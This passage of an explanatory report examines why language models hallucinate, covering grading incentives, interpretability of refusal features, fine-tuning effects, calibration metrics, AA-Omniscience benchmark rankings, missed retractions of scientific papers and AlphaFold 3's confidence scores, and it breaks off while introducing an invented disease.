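After pre-training, the initial training on a large corpus, developers train the model on example answers and feedback. This post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it.

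If a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model with a 30% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.3 if it guesses and 0 if it abstains. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains, even though it makes more false statements.

The paper proposes subtracting points for errors and telling the model the rule in advance. The test sets a confidence target t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For a model with a probability q of being right, a guess is worth

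q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when q is greater than t. The table shows the expected score of a guess at two levels of confidence; abstaining always scores 0.

| Confidence target t | Cost of an error | Guess at 30% confidence | Guess at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

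(The paper prints a cost of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a hallucination. They doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would solve the problem while developers compete on the main benchmarks, so they want those benchmarks to penalise wrong answers too. Galactica's citation tests also gave no credit for "I don't know".

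The arithmetic is sound, but it does not show how much grading contributes to the errors of actual assistants. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describes the work as "entirely theoretical". Kalai and colleagues themselves cite several post-training methods that reduce hallucination, so the incentive to guess does not always determine how a model behaves. *Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 under a title that emphasizes the grading argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

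### How a familiar name can suppress a refusal

An assistant that abstains needs some internal signal that it lacks the answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. At each layer, Gemma 2 represents a token as a long list of numbers. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Some directions are active only for text with a recognisable property.

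Ferrando and colleagues asked language models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the models' activations for directions that were active for one group and inactive for the other. The directions that best separated the groups did so for all four subjects and were in the middle layers. One direction for unknown names was active for the made-up player "Michael Joordan" and the made-up film "20 Angry Men".

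To test whether these directions affect answers, the team added them to the list of numbers x while the model was running. For a direction d, they replaced x with x + αd, where α sets the strength of the change. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller Gemma model refuse almost every time. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights sharply reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction reduced them only slightly, though in one example it led the model to invent details about a player who does not exist.

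The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name. Those layers normally carry stored facts about the name to the answer. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The directions the team found in the base model also controlled refusals in the chat version, so post-training had probably reused an existing signal.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's researchers report a similar mechanism in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how internal features, their term for such recognisable patterns of activity, affect one another. When they ran Haiku as a base model and gave it the start of a sentence about the sport "Michael Batkin" plays, it answered pickleball. They then asked the assistant the same thing, and it replied that it could find no record of such a sportsman.

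In the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user asks a question. Features for familiar names and known answers suppress them, so the model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features in a question about Batkin, an unfamiliar name, the model named an apparently random sport.

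The same mechanism can produce a false citation. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined to answer the same question about Josh Batson, one of the researchers behind the study. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-name features, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had recognised the name without recalling a correct title. When the team inhibited the known-name features strongly enough, the model declined the Karpathy question too.

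Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The interventions had to be strong compared with normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The Karpathy case is good evidence that a familiar name can suppress a refusal, but it does not show how often this causes false citations.

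Later studies suggest that errors about familiar subjects are harder to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training a Llama model to decline 1,000 questions that had produced hallucinations unconnected with what the model had learned about the subject. The model then declined 82% of new questions of this type, but only 28% of those where the false answer drew on associations with a familiar subject. Training directly on the second type raised refusals only to 33%.

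Models may also answer questions about unfamiliar names instead of refusing. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested models on 15 kinds of question about invented subjects, such as a person's country, and often got a definite answer. Models answered more often when one simple formula could convert the internal representation of a subject into that of its answer, plausibly because such a formula gives some output for any name, even an invented one.

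Relying on familiarity also causes problems with obscure subjects. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) reports that systems that abstain on unfamiliar names abstain more often when a name is rarely mentioned. A scientific assistant that behaves this way could decline to answer questions about little-known authors whose work it could have cited correctly, while still making confident mistakes about famous ones.

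### Training a model on new facts

Developers often adapt a general model to a scientific field by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Some researchers suspected that this encourages hallucination, because if the examples contain facts that the model does not already have in its weights, it may learn to give answers it has no basis for.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. The researchers asked the base model each question with ten different sets of example questions. For each set, they took the model's most probable answer and sixteen random samples. If none of the answers was correct, they labelled the fact unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on data sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

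The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at the point of best performance, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. Harm came with longer training. Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern in a formula for accuracy in per cent:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned / all examples)

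Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had previously recalled reliably. When trained only on unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of questions about those previously reliable facts correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. Stopping early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the loss.

These results had two possible explanations. The model might have learned a habit of guessing, or the new facts might have damaged its memory of old ones. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, used invented places to tell the two apart. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes as names. The researchers taught a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which country each place was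 in, then tested it on real places.

If fine-tuning taught a general habit of guessing, both kinds of name should have done similar harm. They did not. After a million new facts, accuracy on real places had fallen by 39 percentage points with the realistic names and by at most 4 with the codes. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, the team gradually replaced parts of the names with code. The more closely the model's internal representation of the new names resembled that of real cities, the more it forgot:

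| Type of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random code | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan slightly towards Greece, because the two names have similar representations. Many such pushes can make a correct answer wrong. Kaplan and colleagues therefore describe the problem as forgetting, and count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning.

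They also found that self-distillation cut the loss of accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. In self-distillation, developers save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalise later versions whose output probabilities drift from the copy's. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, also preserved old facts, but the model then learned almost no new ones.

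The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the questions were about simple facts. Still, the finding matters for scientific models, because many drugs, genes and compounds have similar names. A developer who adds thousands of new compounds may want to test whether the model still gives correct answers about the old ones.

### Whether models can escape the bound

A model can avoid hallucination by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". It makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated as a model of language, so δ is large and the inequality permits an error rate of zero. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

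Giving up calibration does not by itself prevent hallucination, however. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, use "innovation" to mean the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. The version of the original theorem with the weakest assumptions left open the possibility that a large enough corpus would prevent hallucination, but Das and Srivastava proved that more data alone cannot eliminate it in a model that innovates. The way to avoid hallucination is to repeat what the data contains or to abstain.

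That conclusion depends on a narrow definition of truth. In this framework, a statement is a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, and a hallucination otherwise. A correct conclusion that follows from two papers but nobody has written down would count as a hallucination. The framework also treats all unseen statements as equally likely to be facts, which is plainly wrong for arithmetic or mathematical proofs. The framework suits references much better, because nobody can deduce from theory whether a particular paper exists.

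Another objection is that the bound describes base models, while most people use assistants. Post-training can make a model less well calibrated, as OpenAI found with GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. If δ were 0.2 in the example with 100 million references, the lower bound would fall to zero. The inequality therefore cannot be used to predict how often a given assistant will invent a reference, but it does show that an assistant without access to a rare fact has to abstain or risk an error.

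Other theoretical work examines whether errors can become rare without disappearing. It uses a model by Kleinberg and Mullainathan in which an algorithm receives examples from an unknown language, defined as a set of valid strings, and must produce new ones. They proved that an algorithm can eventually do this without errors, but later work found that it may have to give up much of the language's variety. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) allows errors to continue forever at a limited rate. Even if the share of errors in the output must approach zero, an algorithm can then generate some collections of languages that it could not generate with a finite number of errors. These results concern endless sequences, so they give no error rate for a model trained on a finite corpus.

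Scale and reasoning reduce some errors more than others. A larger model can store more of the facts that its corpus repeats, and the bound does not imply errors on those. Errors on facts that appear only once are harder to remove. Kalai and Vempala note that in many kinds of data the share of items that appear once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. Reasoning helps when the model has the information but uses a poor method. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps, spelled "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted one D. Reasoning cannot produce information the model lacks, such as the page numbers of an article it has never seen.

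Search can supply the missing fact, but Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Kalai and Vempala note that a database can help even if developers build it entirely from the training data. The model can then look up references that appear many times in the corpus instead of relying on what its weights have stored.

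## What a model can recall and what it claims to know

Abstaining prevents errors only if a model declines questions it would get wrong, and it withholds correct answers if the model also declines questions it would get right. To check this, a tester has to find out which facts the model can recall. That is difficult because a model may give a fact in reply to one question and miss it when the question is reworded.

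### Defining the knowledge boundary

The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) starts from a single piece of knowledge and the set Q of all question-and-answer pairs that express it. Testers can try only some of these pairs, a smaller set written Q̂. For each pair, P(a | q) is the probability that the model gives the right answer a to the question q, and ε is a threshold. Every piece of knowledge then belongs to one of four types:

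- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for every pair in Q̂. The model gives the answer under every wording the tester tries.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge: P(a | q) > ε for at least one pair in Q, but P(a | q) < ε for at least one pair in Q̂. Some wordings work and others fail.
- Model-specific unknown knowledge: P(a | q) < ε for every pair in Q. People know the answer, but no wording gets it from this model.
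- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge: Q is empty, because nobody knows the answer.

These types give three nested boundaries. The outward boundary contains only what the model recalls under every wording tried. The parametric boundary also includes prompt-sensitive knowledge, so it contains everything the weights can produce under some wording. The universal boundary contains everything people know and can express as a question and answer.

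Take the invented drug dorvapine again, and suppose that the liver enzyme CYP3A4 breaks it down. With ε set at 0.5, a tester might find these probabilities:

| Question | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|
| Which enzyme breaks down dorvapine? | 0.8 |
| Dorvapine is a substrate of which enzyme? | 0.7 |
| Name the CYP isoform responsible for dorvapine clearance. | 0.2 |

A tester who asks only the first two questions will place the fact inside the outward boundary, and one who also asks the third will place it outside, although the model has not changed. The parametric boundary is even harder to locate. One success shows that a fact lies inside it, but repeated failures don't show that a fact lies outside, because an untried wording might work. When Gekhman and colleagues labelled a fact "unknown", the label therefore meant that prompts using ten sets of example questions had not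 produced the answer.

With a threshold of ε = 0.1, a model that gives the right answer 15% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time passes the test. Only a threshold of at least 0.5 guarantees that a passing model's most probable answer is the right one.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured a similar gap between occasional and consistent success in *Humanity's First Exam*, which uses elementary tasks instead of scientific facts. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and ran each prompt repeatedly. The five best models could solve at least one prompt in every family, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of families. Across all 18 models, the gap ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Most of the remaining errors involved reading images, so these figures do not measure how well models recall scientific facts. They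 do show how much inconsistency a test can miss when it asks each question once, in one wording.

The survey assumes that models know nothing beyond the universal boundary, though it allows for possible exceptions. Models have since contributed to new mathematics, including the formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem that Kelly and colleagues mention. Because a model works out such a result step by step, a boundary defined by questions with known answers describes it poorly and describes recall much better.

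### Answering too much and refusing too much

The questions a model answers confidently need not match either its outward or its parametric knowledge boundary. It may answer questions whose answers it cannot recall, or refuse questions it could answer (over-refusal).

To detect when a model answers beyond what it can recall, a tester needs questions that the model cannot answer from its training. Bang and colleagues generate questions about things that do not exist, such as a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse. A model might describe the shop as having a unique collection of novels. Since no training text describes the shop, any such description is a hallucination.

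A different task tests facts that a model ought to have. Its short questions are based on Wikipedia, on the assumption that most advanced models were trained on it. Ideally, a model answers every question. But a model does not retain everything in its training data, so a refusal may be accurate because the fact is missing from its weights.

A stricter test of over-refusal would return to the questions that the model declined, ask them in other words or insist on an answer, and count the correct replies:

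over-refusal rate = (questions declined but answerable) / (all answerable questions)

"Answerable" here means answerable under at least one of the wordings tried, so the result depends on how thoroughly the tester searches for wordings. Automation can widen the search. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, use reinforcement learning to train an agent that questions a model and builds two sets of questions, one the model can answer confidently and one it cannot. They found these sets comparable to human-written benchmarks.

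Efforts to reduce a model's overconfidence can make it too cautious. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* reports this effect when a model is instructed to check its own answers. The survey also finds that existing refusal methods do not distinguish what one model doesn't know from what nobody knows. A scientist needs different replies in the two cases. If a compound's melting point has been published but the model doesn't know it, the model should refer the scientist to a database, but if nobody has measured it, the model should say that the experiment remains to be done.

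### Measuring confidence

Researchers can estimate a model's confidence by averaging the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, or by asking the same question many times and measuring how often the answers agree in meaning. They can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether an answer is right. Companies often do not release token probabilities, so outside testers rely on repeated sampling and stated confidence. The survey cites work in which assistants trained on human feedback stated confidence that was better calibrated than their token probabilities, though other work found that models tended not to express uncertainty in words.

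A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. A tester sorts n answers into groups B₁ to B_M by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × | acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ) |

where |Bₘ| is the number of answers in a group, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose an assistant answers 100 chemistry questions as follows:

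| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.03 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0.2 × 0 = 0 |

The ECE is 0.13, so stated confidence differs from accuracy by 13 percentage points on average. The assistant in this example is overconfident, but an equally underconfident one would have the same ECE.

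A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. The assistant got 63 answers right, so it would have had an ECE of zero if it had stated 63% every time. Testers therefore also measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. One such measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Here it is about 0.59, not much better than the 0.5 of a model that gives every answer the same confidence.

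Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) tested stated confidence in chemistry with ChemBench, a benchmark of more than 2,700 questions. They asked several models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. These ratings are not probabilities, so they do not directly give an ECE, but right answers should at least receive higher ratings than wrong ones. For some models, the ratings had no significant relation to correctness, and some of the overconfident answers concerned chemical safety. On average, the best models still outscored the best human chemists in the study, so a high score was not a good reason to trust a model's confidence ratings. The models date from 2024, and the result does not show how well their successors judge their own answers.

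### Ranking models by accuracy and by net score

A model can also express doubt by not answering, and a benchmark can reward it for doing so at the right time. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built such a benchmark, *AA-Omniscience*, at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Its 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, the humanities and the sciences. An automated agent wrote them from authoritative sources and filtered out any that were ambiguous or too easy.

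Models take the test without search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if confident, and that abstaining is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that the model is not certain counts as no attempt. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and abstaining replies, the three main scores are

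accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right, including those it answered partially or not at all. It excludes correct answers, so it differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong.

The next table shows how the models' ranking in November 2025 depended on the score used. Jackson and colleagues reported the accuracies, the index for Claude 4.1 Opus, and the hallucination rates for the other three models. The remaining values are approximate and follow from the formulas. In the last column, a wrong answer loses three points instead of one.

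| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Omniscience Index | Score if an error costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 | −109 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 | −78 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 4.8 | −58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 | −50 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy among all the models tested. Claude 4.1 Opus ranked first on the index, and GPT-5 ranked below Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly. Haiku would rank first among these four models if each error subtracted three points.

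The index deducts one point for an error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5 in Kalai and colleagues' scheme. That is lenient for many scientific uses. Someone looking up a dose would not accept one wrong answer for every right one, though someone looking for ideas might. The last column is only a rough guide because models might decline to answer more often if the instructions stated a higher penalty.

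On this index, a model that refused every question would score 0, which in November 2025 would have put it fourth out of the 36 models tested. The most cautious of those models still attempted 42% of the questions.

### Results in late 2026

Over the following year, the highest index on the original version of the test rose from 4.8 to 44, which Artificial Analysis recorded for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out those that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it.

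Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the standings at the start of November 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score (the index's new name), at 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and 11% hallucination rate imply that it answered about 59% correctly and only 5% wrongly. If each error subtracted three points, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

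A low hallucination rate alone is little evidence of how much a model can recall. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but since it was not among the top three by net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. On the earlier version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Still, hallucinating less can make a model more useful overall, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) lists fewer hallucinations as one of two main reasons for that model's rise in the company's general ranking. Google had released Argon and Carbon only to selected users when Artificial Analysis tested them (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

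A model that knows more can also be less cautious. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the original questions. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, but the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. Because correct and wrong answers both increased by 1.8 points, the model's index stayed the same. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, and about a quarter of those attempts were wrong. The questions are meant to be so hard that only an expert in the field could answer them, so an ordinary user would probably see a lower share of errors.

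The current Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the company's overall ranking, gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and avoidance of hallucination a separate weight of 5%. This partly meets Kalai and colleagues' call for wrong answers to be penalised in the rankings that developers watch most closely.

Results by scientific field are less informative. In 2025, models from three companies led the six broad subject areas, so the best model for health was not necessarily the best for engineering. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis scales the scores within each area before comparing them, so readers can see which models do best on health questions, but not whether models in general are more reliable on health than on law.

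Safeguards also complicate the scientific results. Anthropic sends some of Fable's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity requests to an older model because the answers might help someone cause harm. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of tasks in its general index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, so the published score combines results from both models. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, another testing company, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology questions. Vals AI published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Such refusals result from the developer's policy and aren't evidence of what the model can recall.

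### What moves the boundary

Galactica's citations showed that a model recalls a fact more reliably when the fact appears often in its training corpus. Most scientific findings appear in few places, so a model may recall a field's textbook results but miss the details of its current research.

A model cannot recall a paper published after its training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. In practice, its knowledge may end earlier. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* cites a study in which Meta's LLaMA 2 tended to give information from years such as 2019, although its training data ran to 2022. This is likely because the training data contains fewer mentions of recent results, which have had little time to gather citations, news reports and textbook entries.

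Outdated facts are a particular problem for confidence measures. Suppose that a medical society lowers the recommended dose of a drug after a model's cutoff. The model can still recall the old dose with high probability, however the question is worded, because thousands of training documents gave that dose. Repeated samples will agree perfectly. Calibration measured on older questions will not reveal the error either, because the old answer was right when people wrote the training text. AA-Omniscience is of limited help, since fewer than 2% of its original questions depended on information that first became available in 2025.

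Paywalls may also keep scientific text out of a corpus. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, describe a "copyright-sensitive" boundary, set by licences and copyright law, on what developers can use. They rely on earlier literature for this and do not measure its effect on recall. The boundary can fall within a single paper. Galactica's corpus held only the abstract for most papers, so the model could learn a study's main result without seeing the methods, side effects or failed experiments. Researchers could measure the effect directly by comparing a model's recall of details from open and paywalled papers with similar dates and citation counts.

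Without such a test, it is easy to misjudge what a model does not know. Jaaouine and King gave six language models the abstracts of eight papers on yeast in their prompts, assuming the models did not already have this material in their weights. But all eight papers were open access and seven had appeared by 2022, so some of the models may well have seen them in training. A correct detail in a summary could then have come from the weights instead of the abstract.

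### Proteins as a hard case

The definition of the knowledge boundary assumes that someone knows the answer, but protein models often predict answers that nobody knows. Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid in the chain, and databases contain far more of these sequences than biologists have studied in the laboratory. If no one has determined what a protein does, its function counts as model-agnostic unknown knowledge, yet a model may still predict it correctly.

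Taylor and colleagues tested whether Galactica could describe the functions of proteins from their sequences. The annotations were good and improved as the models grew when the training data contained similar sequences, but performance levelled off when it did not. The larger models had probably become better at transferring a description from one protein to its relatives, without learning to work out the function of an unfamiliar one. Predictions become gradually less reliable as sequences get further from the training data, but the model's descriptions remain equally fluent.

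AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and the molecules that bind to them, and gives a confidence score with each prediction. It starts with atoms in random positions and refines them in steps until they form a structure. Many proteins have disordered regions, which have no fixed shape. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), who introduced the model, reported that it could produce plausible, compact structure in these regions, and called this hallucination. To reduce it, they added predictions from an earlier AlphaFold model to the training data. That model usually predicted long, loose loops in disordered regions, and AlphaFold 3 learned to do the same. Hallucination became much less common but did not disappear.

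AlphaFold 3 also estimates, from 0 to 100, how well each atom's position relative to its neighbours would agree with an experiment. Invented structure in disordered regions usually receives a very low score, so a biologist who checks the scores can ignore those regions. The score works well for this error because the developers could train it against many structures that laboratories had already determined, which let the model learn where its predictions tend to go wrong.

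Other errors are harder to catch with these scores. A low score may mean that a region has no fixed shape, or that it has one and the model failed to predict it. The first case is like a question with no single answer, and the second is like a question that has an answer this model cannot give. The biologist would need further evidence to tell them apart. A high score also has limits because it concerns local geometry, and some proteins take different shapes in different conditions. Abramson and colleagues give the example of a ligase (a type of enzyme) that is open on its own and closed when a small molecule binds to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases. Each part of that structure could be accurate in its local detail while the overall shape was wrong for the unbound protein. Even a good structure does not establish what the protein does.

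Developers could train a similar score for a language model on questions with known answers. One method, conformal prediction, returns a set of candidate answers instead of a single confidence value. The tester uses questions with known answers to choose how large the set must be to include the right answer in, say, 90% of cases. That rate is guaranteed only on average, over questions like those the tester used, and it can fail on other kinds. Probes of a model's internal activity have a similar limitation, and *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* lists their ability to work across subjects as an open problem. A score that performs well on familiar drugs therefore needs another test before a chemist relies on it for newly discovered compounds, and that test requires compounds whose properties someone has already measured.

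## What the literature says and what is reliable

Recall tests count the published answer as correct, so a model can score well by recalling a paper perfectly and still mislead readers if the paper was wrong or later work has superseded it. Evidence on how well a paper's conclusion has held up is in other documents, such as a retraction notice or a later study with a different result, and sometimes nobody has published it.

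### Retractions that models do not mention

When a journal retracts a paper, it tells readers not to rely on the results. The paper usually stays online with a mark, often "RETRACTED" in front of the title. Some journals instead publish the notice as a separate document with its own digital object identifier (DOI), so the paper and the notice can reach a training corpus or a search index separately.

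Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested GPT-4o mini on papers whose problems it had the best chance of knowing about. From 56,705 records of retracted or questioned papers, they selected those with the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media, then removed papers without usable abstracts, which left 217. Journals had retracted most of these, and the rest had corrections, expressions of concern or public criticism. The team gave the model each paper's title and abstract and asked it 30 times to rate the research on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment.

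None of the 6,510 replies mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. For 73% of the papers, the average rating was between three stars ("internationally excellent") and four ("world leading"). The team also accidentally submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts. The model rated these low, at an average of 1.01 and 1.13 stars, when the retraction notice was in the prompt.

In a second test, the team extracted 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. The model called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research in about two-thirds of the 610 replies, and plainly false in 1.1%. One claim was that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah. The only fossil of this species is a forgery, and the journal retracted the paper in 2012. The replies were more cautious on some health topics. For five claims, three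 of them about COVID-19, all ten replies expressed doubt.

The two-thirds figure is not an error rate, because a retraction removes the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, and other studies may support it. The team left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, since their findings may still be valid. They did not ask the model about similar claims from sound papers, so the test cannot show whether it accepted retracted claims less often than others.

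A model might also be able to identify a retraction but not mention it when asked about something else. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) directly asked three models without web access whether each of 161 prominent retracted papers had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B recognised 18% of the retractions, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16% and DeepSeek R1 12%. The models often justified a wrong answer with some version of "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted." They had apparently relied on the abstract to indicate a retraction, rather than on their training data.

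The models did retain some information. All three recognised the same 14 papers, where chance would predict about one or none. Given the full text of unretracted papers, they wrongly reported a retraction in only about 0.1% of usable replies, though nearly half the replies were missing or in the wrong format. Some false alarms came with a complete retraction notice, including an invented journal reference and a list of works the paper had supposedly copied.

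Chatbots are more likely to wrongly flag a paper as retracted when its author has a bad reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 references. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with an exceptional number of retractions, 50 were Boldt's intact papers, and the rest were by other people named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers but only about 4.5% of those by the namesakes. This suggests that they relied partly on associations with the author, much as a familiar name can lead a model to answer a question it should decline.

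### Why retrieval does not solve the problem

A retriever selects passages that match the question, and retracting a paper does not change how well it matches. If the index holds a copy from before the retraction, that copy has no retraction notice, so the system can cite the paper accurately and still give an unreliable answer.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They used the ten most cited retracted papers and five recently retracted ones. For each paper, they asked for an overview of the topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper. They then asked whether the journal had retracted it, and why. The table shows for how many of the 15 papers each tool answered all five questions correctly, and how many it included in an overview or list without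 a warning.

| Tool | All five answers correct | Included without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The last three tools, which their makers sell for research, did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that several of them search fixed databases that miss recent retractions, though the test could not establish the cause. The scoring was strict in that a reply calling a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong, and one wrong answer out of five meant the tool failed on that paper. In the overviews, however, a tool got credit for leaving a paper out even if it had failed to find it. With only 15 papers, 13 of them medical, small differences between tools mean little,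 and paid or newer versions may do better. Still, the results show that tools with access to the literature can miss retractions.

### An invented disease

Authors post preprints before peer review, so a false finding can appear in one within days. In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They described it in two blog posts and two preprints.

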